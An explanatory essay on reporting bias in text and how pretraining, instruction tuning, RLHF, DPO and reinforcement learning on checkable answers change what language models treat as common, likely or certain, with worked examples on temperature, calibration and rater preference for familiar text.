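# How instruction tuning and preference training change language models' sense of what is common

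## How text misrepresents what is common, and how models are trained on it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Its output about what is common, normal or likely comes initially from that text, and text is a poor record of how common things are.

Most people will agree that bananas are typically yellow. Yet *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, or a little over four times as frequent. Readers already assume that a banana is yellow, so writers leave the colour out but mention it when the banana is unripe.

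The *world frequency* of yellow bananas is how often bananas are yellow. Their *text frequency* is how often yellow bananas appear in a body of text. *Reporting bias* is the gap between world frequency and text frequency, and it arises because people leave out the obvious and report the unusual.

Developers call a model that has learned only from text in this way a *base model*. They then train it further on example answers and on judgments of which answer is better, and they call this later training *post-training*. Post-training changes which answers the model gives as normal, likely or certain. It might correct the distortion that the model inherits from text, or it might leave the distortion in place but make it harder to see behind sensible-looking answers. To tell which has happened, readers need to know something about how base models behaved and what each stage of training rewards.

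### Counting words and counting events

The term reporting bias comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). Researchers in their field, who built programs that collect general knowledge by reading, usually assumed that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" occurs some fifteen times as often as "was on time". People mention somebody's head 18.9 million times and somebody's gallbladder 17,419 times, although nearly everyone has both.

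Travel accidents allow a stricter comparison because official statistics exist for them. The table compares US figures for 2006 with the web counts. Its last column divides mentions by crashes. Only the order of magnitude of this ratio is meaningful, because the web text covers many years and countries.

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
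| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Per mile traveled, motorcycles were about 650 times as likely to crash as airplanes, but people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Text misrepresents how common things are in different ways, so no single correction factor could undo the bias. Text can preserve the correct order while exaggerating the rarer thing. Brown hair gets more mentions than red hair (594,997 against 382,989), but red hair is still over-represented. Gordon and Van Durme also note that unusual things go unmentioned when nobody cares about them, such as a scratch on the left bicep, and that the bias differs between an encyclopedia, a novel and a tabloid.

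Text does carry indirect evidence about what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Counting phrases extracts little of this evidence, but a system that generalises across many contexts might learn a good deal from it. People who have to learn about something from what others say face the same difficulty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals were consistent with the limited colour information in sighted people's speech.

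### What the early models did with the gap

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) asked whether language models generalise past the bias. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. All three are tiny by present standards. They used published US statistics to estimate how often twenty actions and events, from thinking and breathing to being murdered, happen in a lifetime. They then examined the scores the models gave to the matching verbs in sentence templates such as "The person is ...".

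The models were further from reality than raw phrase counts. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. It was 2.94 for phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Being murdered makes up less than two trillionths of the real total for the twenty items, but it made up 3.0% of the text counts, 5.2% of BERT's scores and 7.9% of RoBERTa's. Longer outputs also mixed the ordinary with the lurid. GPT-2 continued a prompt about a man turning on a faucet with water flowing in the bathtub under one method of choosing words, and with the man's blood "sprayed everywhere" under another.

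The details of this result are uncertain because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about some individual actions, including breathing. The test's odd design also weakens the result, because it compares how a model continues a sentence with how people spend their lives. People rarely write "The person is breathing" unless there was some doubt about it, so a model that predicted text perfectly would fail the test.

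Colour allows a cleaner test. Shwartz and Choi had also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, which has its own reporting bias. Paik and colleagues instead asked crowd workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how frequently each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They turned the ratings into a distribution for each object and sorted the objects into those with one typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can be any colour (cars).

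As expected, a colour word came right before the any-colour objects in about 20% of their mentions in Google Books, and before the single-colour objects in under 6%. For single-colour objects, the colour distributions from fourteen text-only models correlated at 0.63 with these text counts but at only 0.40 with the human ratings. The correlations were similar for the other two groups of objects. Models also trained on images matched the human ratings more closely.

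The human ratings measure how common people judge each colour to be, on a coarse scale, rather than how common it actually is. They put carrots at about 80% orange, which probably reflects the rating scale more than the actual proportion of orange carrots. The ratings are good enough to show which colour is most common, but they are fairly poor evidence about proportions.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material, size and which objects appear together, with labelled photographs as the standard. They found that the colour most often mentioned with penguins in Wikipedia is blue, because a species called the blue penguin has an article. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in their tests, and the researchers concluded that the solution lay in the data.

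That conclusion held only for the model sizes they tried. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested far larger models on the same 521 objects, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with the object changed each time, and the score was how often the model's top colour matched the human one. Picking the most frequent colour in text scores 36.3%. With five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM reached 64.9% and GPT-3 63.1%. On single-colour objects, where reporting bias should have the strongest effect, both scored above 80%. Of ten PaLM errors that the researchers drew at random from that group, only one was plainly wrong (red picnic baskets); the others were arguable, such as yellow mangoes.

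Without solved examples in the prompt, PaLM's score fell to 42.6%, and its colour distributions correlated at 0.66 with text counts and 0.46 with people's judgments. With five examples, the correlations were 0.60 with text and 0.66 with people. So changing the prompt was enough to make the same model match people more closely than text. When Liu and colleagues replaced "most" with "few" in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 22.5%, as it should if the model responds to the quantifier. They suggest that large models may respond to such words and to longer context, while small ones reproduce word pairs. PaLM is the safer evidence about base models, because the GPT-3 version names in the paper leave it unclear whether OpenAI had already tuned those models to follow instructions.

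Small models reproduced or worsened the bias, while large ones partly avoided it on one easy property when the prompt helped them. Nearly all of these results predate the post-training used on current models, so they describe models before that training and are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

### Probabilities, sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

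Suppose that after "The banana was" a model gives green 50%, yellow 40% and brown 10% (invented figures, ignoring all other words). Whoever runs the model can change these probabilities before sampling by setting a *temperature*, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 it squares the probabilities, giving about 60%, 38% and 2% after rescaling. At T = 2 it takes square roots, giving about 43%, 38% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of green approaches 100%.

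Using a temperature below one is a form of *sharpening*, which means raising the probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them, so that already likely answers become more likely. Sharpening does harm in this example because the leading answer is the one that text over-reports. If yellow had been the leading answer, sharpening would have hidden the bias and also removed green from the answers.

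*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

summed over the possible answers. It gives 1.36 bits for the original figures, 1.10 bits at T = 0.5 and 1.51 bits at T = 2. Three equally likely colours would have 1.58 bits, and a single certain answer has zero. Entropy has nothing to do with being right. A model that always answers "green" and one that always answers "yellow" both have an entropy of zero.

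### Pretraining and instruction tuning

The description of the training stages below follows *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who helped build the open model Tülu 3. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full training recipes. By 2026 those recipes involve many rounds of training, but their parts are familiar.

*Pretraining* produces the base model. The model predicts each token in the training text from the tokens before it. The penalty, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

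This does reward matching a frequency. Take a context in which writers put "green" 81% of the time and "yellow" 19%, roughly the ratio in Google's books. If the model gives "green" the probability p, its average loss is

−(0.81 · log p + 0.19 · log(1 − p)),

and that is smallest at exactly p = 0.81. A model that had somehow picked up the true share of green bananas and used it here would score worse. What pretraining rewards is text frequency in a given context, and a base model that gives out "green" too readily is doing what its training asked for. The phrase "most bananas are" is a different context with different continuations, which may be why the wording mattered so much for GPT-3.

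A base model also does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in text. *Instruction tuning* fixes this by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. OpenAI used about 10,000 of these examples for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute it only on the answer, so the model learns to produce answers rather than requests.

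The model therefore now does best by matching how often each answer appears in the example set. If a hundred examples ask what colour bananas are and all hundred answers are "yellow", the loss is lowest when "yellow" gets nearly all the probability, whatever share of real bananas is green. People who write example answers try to give a good one each time, and nobody makes one answer in ten "brown", even if one banana in ten is brown. As a result, instruction tuning can make the right answer the most probable while distorting how common the alternatives are.

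### Reward models and RLHF

*Preference training* replaces model answers with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. (In many recent data sets the rater is another language model.) In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback or *RLHF*, developers first use these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). It rests on a standard statistical model of choice named after Bradley and Terry:

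probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

The reward model also learns how frequently people prefer one answer to another. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The real-world frequency of what an answer describes affects the scores only if raters know that frequency and care about it.

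Next, developers train the language model itself to produce answers that score well. They add a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference, the aim is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the same divergence as before and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its score too far ends up exploiting its mistakes.

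Lambert derives the exact solution of this problem:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers earn the same reward, their odds stay exactly as they were in the reference model. If one earns a single point more, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β). That is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

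The penalty is the only part of the RLHF objective that preserves any proportions, and it preserves those of the reference model, which came from text and example answers. If raters are indifferent between answers, the tuned model therefore keeps the reference model's reporting bias. But if they even mildly prefer one answer, a small β can nearly eliminate the other. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. This is one route to *mode collapse*, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few although many are acceptable.

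### DPO

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which dates from 2023, aims at the same objective without either step. Turned around, the solution above expresses the reward in terms of the two models: up to a constant, r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs only pairs of answers, one chosen (y_c) and one rejected (y_r):

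−log σ( β · log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β · log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) ).

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with their starting probabilities. As with the reward model, the only new frequency the training could pick up is how often raters prefer one answer to another. Even that can be missing, because many data sets record only one judgment per pair. The loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the two answers becomes. Lambert describes variants that reduce this effect by assuming that some judgments are wrong.

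DPO may also affect what a model treats as common, because in practice it often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer, with the rejected one's falling faster. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert says the practical effect is not well understood.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The newest of these stages uses a program instead of human preference to score answers wherever a program can check them. The model answers a problem, often after long reasoning, and the checker returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The checker looks for 77 if the problem is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" and runs tests if the answer is code. Training raises the probability of whatever led to correct answers, and goes over the same problems hundreds or thousands of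 times. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this method standard for reasoning models.

The model can learn only from problems it solves on some attempts but not others, so many developers keep only those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time at the start. Many also remove the penalty for diverging from the reference model, because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model and they want the model to explore freely. That penalty is the only term in RLHF that preserves any of the earlier proportions.

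Nothing in the usual reward replaces it. A model that is right on every attempt earns the maximum, whether it reaches 77 by the same method each time or varies its method. In principle, a checker could compare a percentage the model writes with a census figure, which would make the reward depend on a real-world frequency. But the standard problems come from mathematics, code and precisely worded instructions, where the answer rarely depends on how common something is.

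Several 2026 training recipes, including those for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, add a last step that trains one student model to match multiple specialised teacher models. The student also learns whatever sense of what is common and what is rare the teachers acquired in their own training.

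## Typicality, frequency and confidence are different judgments

Someone who says yellow is the normal colour for a banana may mean that a yellow banana is a good example of a banana, that most bananas are yellow, or that "yellow" is the right answer to a question. Each training stage can change one of these judgments without changing the others, so an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the rest. Psychologists began to distinguish these judgments in people long before anyone tested language models.

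### Good examples and common ones

*Typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and a goldfish is a more typical fish than an eel. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published typicality ratings for 565 things in ten categories, including 54 birds and 60 toys. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) reports that 209 native English speakers gave the ratings, on a scale from 1 for the best examples to 7 for the worst.

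Rosch and her colleague Carolyn Mervis proposed that things seem typical when they share many properties with other members of their category and few with members of neighbouring ones. On this account, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) summarises, the most typical members need not be the most common. The standard example is the chicken, which far outnumbers the robin worldwide but has less in common with other birds because it barely flies, does not sing and lives in a shed. "Robin" is therefore a good answer when someone asks for a typical bird, but not when they ask for the most numerous one.

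The psychologist Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, separated three sources of typicality:

- *Central tendency* is similarity to the average member of the category, and is close to what Rosch and Mervis had in mind.
- *Ideals* are the properties that would best serve the goal behind a category. For foods to eat on a diet, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, the ideal is zero calories, although hardly any food has none.
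- *Frequency of instantiation* is how often people come across something as a member of that category.

Barsalou found that general familiarity did not predict typicality, either in everyday categories such as birds or in categories that people form around a goal. His experiments also showed that central tendency and ideals each cause differences in typicality, and that typicality within the same category can depend on different factors in different contexts.

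Typicality therefore depends partly on how often people experience something as a member of its category. Chickens are enormously numerous and familiar to everyone, but this does little to make them seem like typical birds, perhaps because many people encounter them mainly as food. Typicality ratings also reflect resemblance and desirability, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of birds are robins. They do not indicate how often a word appears in text either. When people list members of a category, the members they name most often tend to have somewhat more common names, but typicality ratings show no such relation to word frequency.

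This complicates testing whether language models share people's sense of typicality. Researchers have often compared Rosch's ratings with the probabilities that models give to sentences such as "A robin is a bird". *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports significant correlations in nearly all of Rosch's categories. But models that continue a text, as chatbots do, were less certain about typical members than about atypical ones. One suggested explanation is that people rarely write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird". If so, reporting bias affects the measurement too. According to *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between models' and people's typicality judgments. The models may have had a poor grasp of typicality, or sentence probability may be a poor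 way to measure it.

### Five ways to read a model

Researchers have at least five ways to find out what a model treats as common. The table applies them to bananas, with invented results.

| Reading | Request to the model | Possible result | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | "What colour is a banana?", sent 100 times | "Yellow" 100 times | Whatever spread of answers the request calls for, if any |
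| Token probabilities over options | The same question with three colours to choose from | Yellow 96%, green 3%, brown 1% | The same |
| Stated probability | "What percentage of the bananas on sale today are yellow?" | 70% | A count of bananas |
| Typicality rating | "How good an example of a banana is a green one, from 1 (best) to 7?" | 3 | People's ratings |
| Confidence in an answer | "Which colour is most common, and how sure are you?" | "Yellow", 99% | How often answers given with 99% confidence are correct |

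The answers in the table are consistent. A greengrocer could give all of them in one conversation, and the 70% would not contradict the 99%, because they are answers to different questions.

Repeated sampling and token probabilities are the two most closely related measures. If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, the proportions in a large sample will approach the token probabilities. In practice, the two can differ. A temperature below 1 overrepresents the most likely answer in the sample. A model that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions on different attempts, so the probabilities at the end of one attempt do not describe the spread across attempts. An answer's probability can also be split between different wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Many companies do not release token probabilities, so outside researchers have to rely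 on sampling.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) got very different results from two ways of asking about US states. Repeated requests to name a state produced California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet write out a probability for each of the fifty states, and averaged the results over ten trials. These stated probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

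The test showed that a model whose samples had collapsed onto California could still produce a broad distribution, but it did not show that this distribution describes anything except text. The stated probabilities matched how often the states' names appear in text, where New York comes first, ahead of California and Washington, presumably because "New York" and "Washington" are also the names of cities. A state picked at random has a 2% chance of being California, while an American picked at random has about a 12% chance of living there. The request for probabilities did not specify either of these.

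Zhang, Yu and colleagues call text "typical" when a base model gives it a high probability. This meaning is much closer to text frequency than to what Rosch measured.

### Estimating a distribution or giving the best answer

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) offer a general explanation of why the readings differ. They distinguish *distribution estimation*, learning how often each output occurs, from *response prediction*, returning the one output that will score best. Even someone who knew every relevant probability would behave differently in the two tasks.

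Suppose that 70% of cases are A and 30% are B, and a model has to name the outcome of each case without seeing it. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time. If it instead answers at random, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right in

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Always answering A is the most accurate policy, and matching the true proportions costs twelve percentage points. But anyone who took the model's answers as a picture of the cases would conclude that B never happens.

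The pretraining loss ranks the two policies in the opposite order. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, and a model that gave A 100% would have an infinite loss the first time B came up. Whether 70% or 100% is better therefore depends on what the model is for.

Wagner and Abend classify pretraining as estimating the distribution of text. Later training stages move a model toward response prediction because they favour single helpful answers over distributions. The wording of a prompt can also change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good text model should give "are" a probability close to how often writers use it there. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" almost every time, as long as "are" is the most frequent continuation. In Wagner and Abend's view, a well-functioning model should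 produce different probabilities in these two cases, though earlier researchers had treated the gap as a defect.

Neither task shows how often things happen in the world without further assumptions. Reporting bias makes frequencies in text differ from those in the world even when writers have seen what they describe. The problem is worse when writers are predicting an outcome they haven't seen, because their answers match world frequencies only if they believe the correct probability and choose answers at random in proportion to it. A writer trying to be accurate would not choose answers that way.

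They propose asking for the probability itself, which they call *second-order prediction*. The most accurate reply to "What share of the cases is A?" is 70%, so accuracy and the right distribution no longer conflict. They concede that current models often state poor probabilities, but claim that better knowledge and reasoning could fix this, while more knowledge would not make "always answer A" a good description of the cases.

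Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to confidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure of somebody's date of birth and has no better candidate. It should give that date every time, so its probability of producing the date should be close to 100%. Many researchers have read such probabilities as confidence and concluded that post-training makes models overconfident. Wagner and Abend regard that reading as a category error.

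They are right that a high probability of giving an answer need not express certainty that the answer is correct. But users still lose something useful if a base model's token probabilities happened to show how reliable its answers were and the tuned model's no longer do, whatever the probabilities were supposed to mean. Their argument also doesn't apply to a model that writes "I am 95% sure" and is right 60% of the time.

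### Two kinds of calibration

*Answer calibration* is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If a model gives fifty answers with 80% confidence and forty of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

The usual summary measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

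ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Take a model that answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, but only 45 of those answers are correct, which is 75%. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and 24 are correct, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. This model gets 69% of its answers right. If it attached a confidence of 69% to every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but a user could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right.

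*Outcome calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a model gives to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur in a population. The comparison here is between two distributions, and a common measure is *total variation distance*:

TV = ½ · Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the model's probability for outcome i and q_i is its actual frequency. Suppose a model puts bananas on sale at 70% yellow, 20% green and 10% brown, and a count finds 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.10, which means that a tenth of the probability is on the wrong colour. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no outcome in common have a distance of 1.

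The total variation distance between always answering A and the true 70/30 split is 0.30. The KL divergence from the true split to this policy is infinite, because the policy gives no probability to an outcome that occurs 30% of the time. Total variation is therefore easier to interpret when a model's answers have collapsed onto one option.

A model can have good answer calibration but poor outcome calibration. Suppose it names the most common colour of a hundred objects, with 95% confidence each time, and gets 95 right. Its answer calibration is perfect, but if it also writes that 100% of bananas are yellow and 100% of apples are red, its outcome calibration is poor. More evidence also affects confidence and estimated frequency differently. Someone who finds 700 yellow bananas in a thousand can be almost certain that yellow is the most common colour. Counting more will make them more certain,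 but their estimate of the yellow share will stay near 70%.

Frequency and confidence are equal when the question is about one case picked at random. If 70% of the bananas in a population are yellow, the right confidence that an unseen one is yellow is also 70%. This is probably why people confuse the two so easily.

Outcome calibration also makes sense only for a specified population. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% accepted that the Earth is round, 10% held that it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that estimates how Americans answer should assign "flat" a probability of about 10%. But if the model is estimating the shape of the Earth, scoring it against the survey would penalize it for correctly assigning "flat" almost no probability.

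### What to do when told to "name one"

"Name a US state" has fifty correct answers and no instructions for choosing among them. Should a model give the same one every time?

There is a decent case that a model should give its most probable answer. People usually ask once and want an adequate answer. The most probable answer is rarely wrong or strange, while less probable ones carry some risk of being both. The risk is serious with disputed facts. A model that sampled its answers from the survey about the Earth would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and none of those users would see the spread of opinion that the sampling was meant to represent. Wagner and Abend would prefer the model to tell every user that most people think the Earth is round and that a minority disagrees.

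The case for varying the answer is strongest where many answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same joke about a mugging each time. Such repetition is harmless in one person, but a model that answers millions of people can make one joke, story plot or character's name the standard. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents also need variation, because they treat each answer as one draw from a population. If every simulated voter gives the majority answer, the results leave out the minority.

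This disagreement doesn't arise when a request specifies the distribution. A die should land on 4 in about a sixth of rolls, but in the tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4 in 297 of 600 simulated rolls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports stricter tests, mostly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told it to produce A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, one answer per call, at a temperature of 1. It produced A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it produced only B, so it was using the percentages to choose the likelier option. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

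Raising the temperature would not have corrected these samples. On some targets, GPT-4o gave its top option so much probability that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

Wagner and Abend suggest that concentrating on one answer may be optimal when a prompt calls for a prediction. That reasoning does not apply to a request for a 70/30 split, where the model follows the instruction most accurately by varying its answers. They would have the model write out the distribution and ordinary software make the random draw. GPT-4o could write out the distribution accurately. Across five such tasks, Jang and colleagues measured an average total variation distance of 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of requesting one answer at a time, and 0.03 when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply.

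The 0.03 came from an easy test, because the prompt already contained the target and the model only had to repeat it. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and withheld the real results. GPT-4o's stated distributions were 0.22 away from the real ones on average. When it answered each question as 100 invented respondents, one at a time, the pooled answers were 0.46 away. Stating the distribution was still clearly better, although 0.22 is a large error.

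*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests drawn from behavioural science, found that models that were good at describing human populations tended to be good at simulating them too, although most general-purpose models described them more accurately than they simulated them. The main exception was models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating a population and last at describing one. A researcher who relied only on its stated probabilities would have badly underestimated what it could reproduce, just as one who relied only on sampling would underestimate GPT-4o.

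The request "Name a US state" doesn't specify how often each state should be named, so a model that always answers "California" isn't making a mistake. Its answers are weak evidence of the model's estimate of how common anything is. To learn that estimate, a researcher has to ask about a specific population, such as how many out of a hundred Americans live in California, and then check the number against the census.

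## Whether human raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that a model asked to name a US state answered "California" 95% of the time, which is far more repetitive than the text it learned from. They attribute such repetition partly to the people whose preferences train the model, whereas earlier explanations focused on the training method, such as its tendency to amplify majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer more familiar, predictable text when answers are otherwise equally good, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. If this is right, even a perfect reward model would pass the bias on, because it would accurately reproduce the raters' preferences.

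Their argument has four premises:

1. People like things that are familiar and easy to process.
2. People who rate model answers therefore favour familiar text, even when it is no better.
3. The probability that a base model gives to a text measures how familiar the text is.
4. A reward model trained on the ratings learns to favour the same text.

If all four hold, preference training makes a model's likely answers even more likely. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

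### Familiarity and liking

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the *mere-exposure effect*, people's tendency to like something more just from encountering it repeatedly. Psychologists have since reported the effect for drawings, photographs, music and nonsense words. A common explanation is *processing fluency*, or how easily people take something in. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that the more fluently people process an object, the more they enjoy it. They used this to explain why people like repeated, symmetrical and prototypical things.

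Prototypical things are typical in Rosch's sense, so fluency offers a link between familiarity and typicality. Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) review research in which people classified prototypical dot patterns faster than distorted ones and preferred prototypical dogs, birds, cars and watches. But a thing people rarely see can still be easy to process because it resembles others of its kind.

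Attempts to replicate the mere-exposure effect have had mixed results. In *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, Young (2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces varying numbers of times, then rated how much they would like the person shown in each of those faces and in 24 new ones. Repetition did not affect the ratings in any experiment. The ratings did show a preference for younger faces, so the method could detect an effect.

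Other experiments suggest that repetition increases liking only under some conditions. *When twice is better than once* reports an increase in two experiments, but only when other items came between the repetitions. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, found one only when people were aware of what they had seen. Pooled results for pictures and other visual material show that liking rises with repetition and then falls. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, also point to research in which people like things that are hard to process.

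This reasonably supports a general tendency with many exceptions, but it is only indirect evidence about raters, who compare paragraphs for usefulness rather than rate how much they like a face. Fluency may influence that judgment more than mere exposure does, because research cited by Zhang and colleagues suggests that easily processed statements also seem truer and better.

### The HelpSteer test

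To test whether raters behave this way, Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer y to a request x into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and log π_ref is the logarithm of the probability a base model assigns to that answer. The weight α sets how much familiarity adds to the reward. The noise term ε depends only on the request, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same request. Zhang and colleagues use the base model as the reference model, although preference training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model.

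If answers A and B are equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula reduces to

probability that raters prefer A = σ(α · (log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B))).

When α is zero, familiarity has no effect, and raters are equally likely to choose either answer. When α is positive, they more often choose the answer to which the base model assigns a higher probability.

The ratings come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a data set from Nvidia. A model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each request. About 200 raters in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer separately, so a "preference" in this test is a difference between two scores.

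Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same request that had equal correctness scores, which gave them 6,874 pairs. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated how well the difference in log-probability predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. In a second analysis, they used 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

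| Pairs | Base model | α (standard error) | Increase in odds per standard deviation | Change in win probability from one standard deviation below to one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 times | 17 points |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 times | 19 points |
| 28,283, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 times | 28 points |
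| 28,283, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 times | 29 points |

The estimates are so far from zero that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the effect is moderate. When two answers have equal correctness scores and one is a standard deviation more probable, the more probable one gets the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time using Llama's probabilities and 60% using GLM's. The analysis requires one answer to score higher, so it presumably excluded pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The percentages therefore apply only to pairs whose helpfulness scores differed, and don't show how often familiarity made them differ.

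The test supports a positive α, but its estimates cannot go straight into the reward equation to predict how strongly training will favour likely answers. The equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens, while the test uses the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the sum.

Zhang and colleagues also examined four other data sets with five smaller base models. They drew 2,500 pairs from each data set and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher probability. For every base model, this happened more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the larger models tended to have higher rates.

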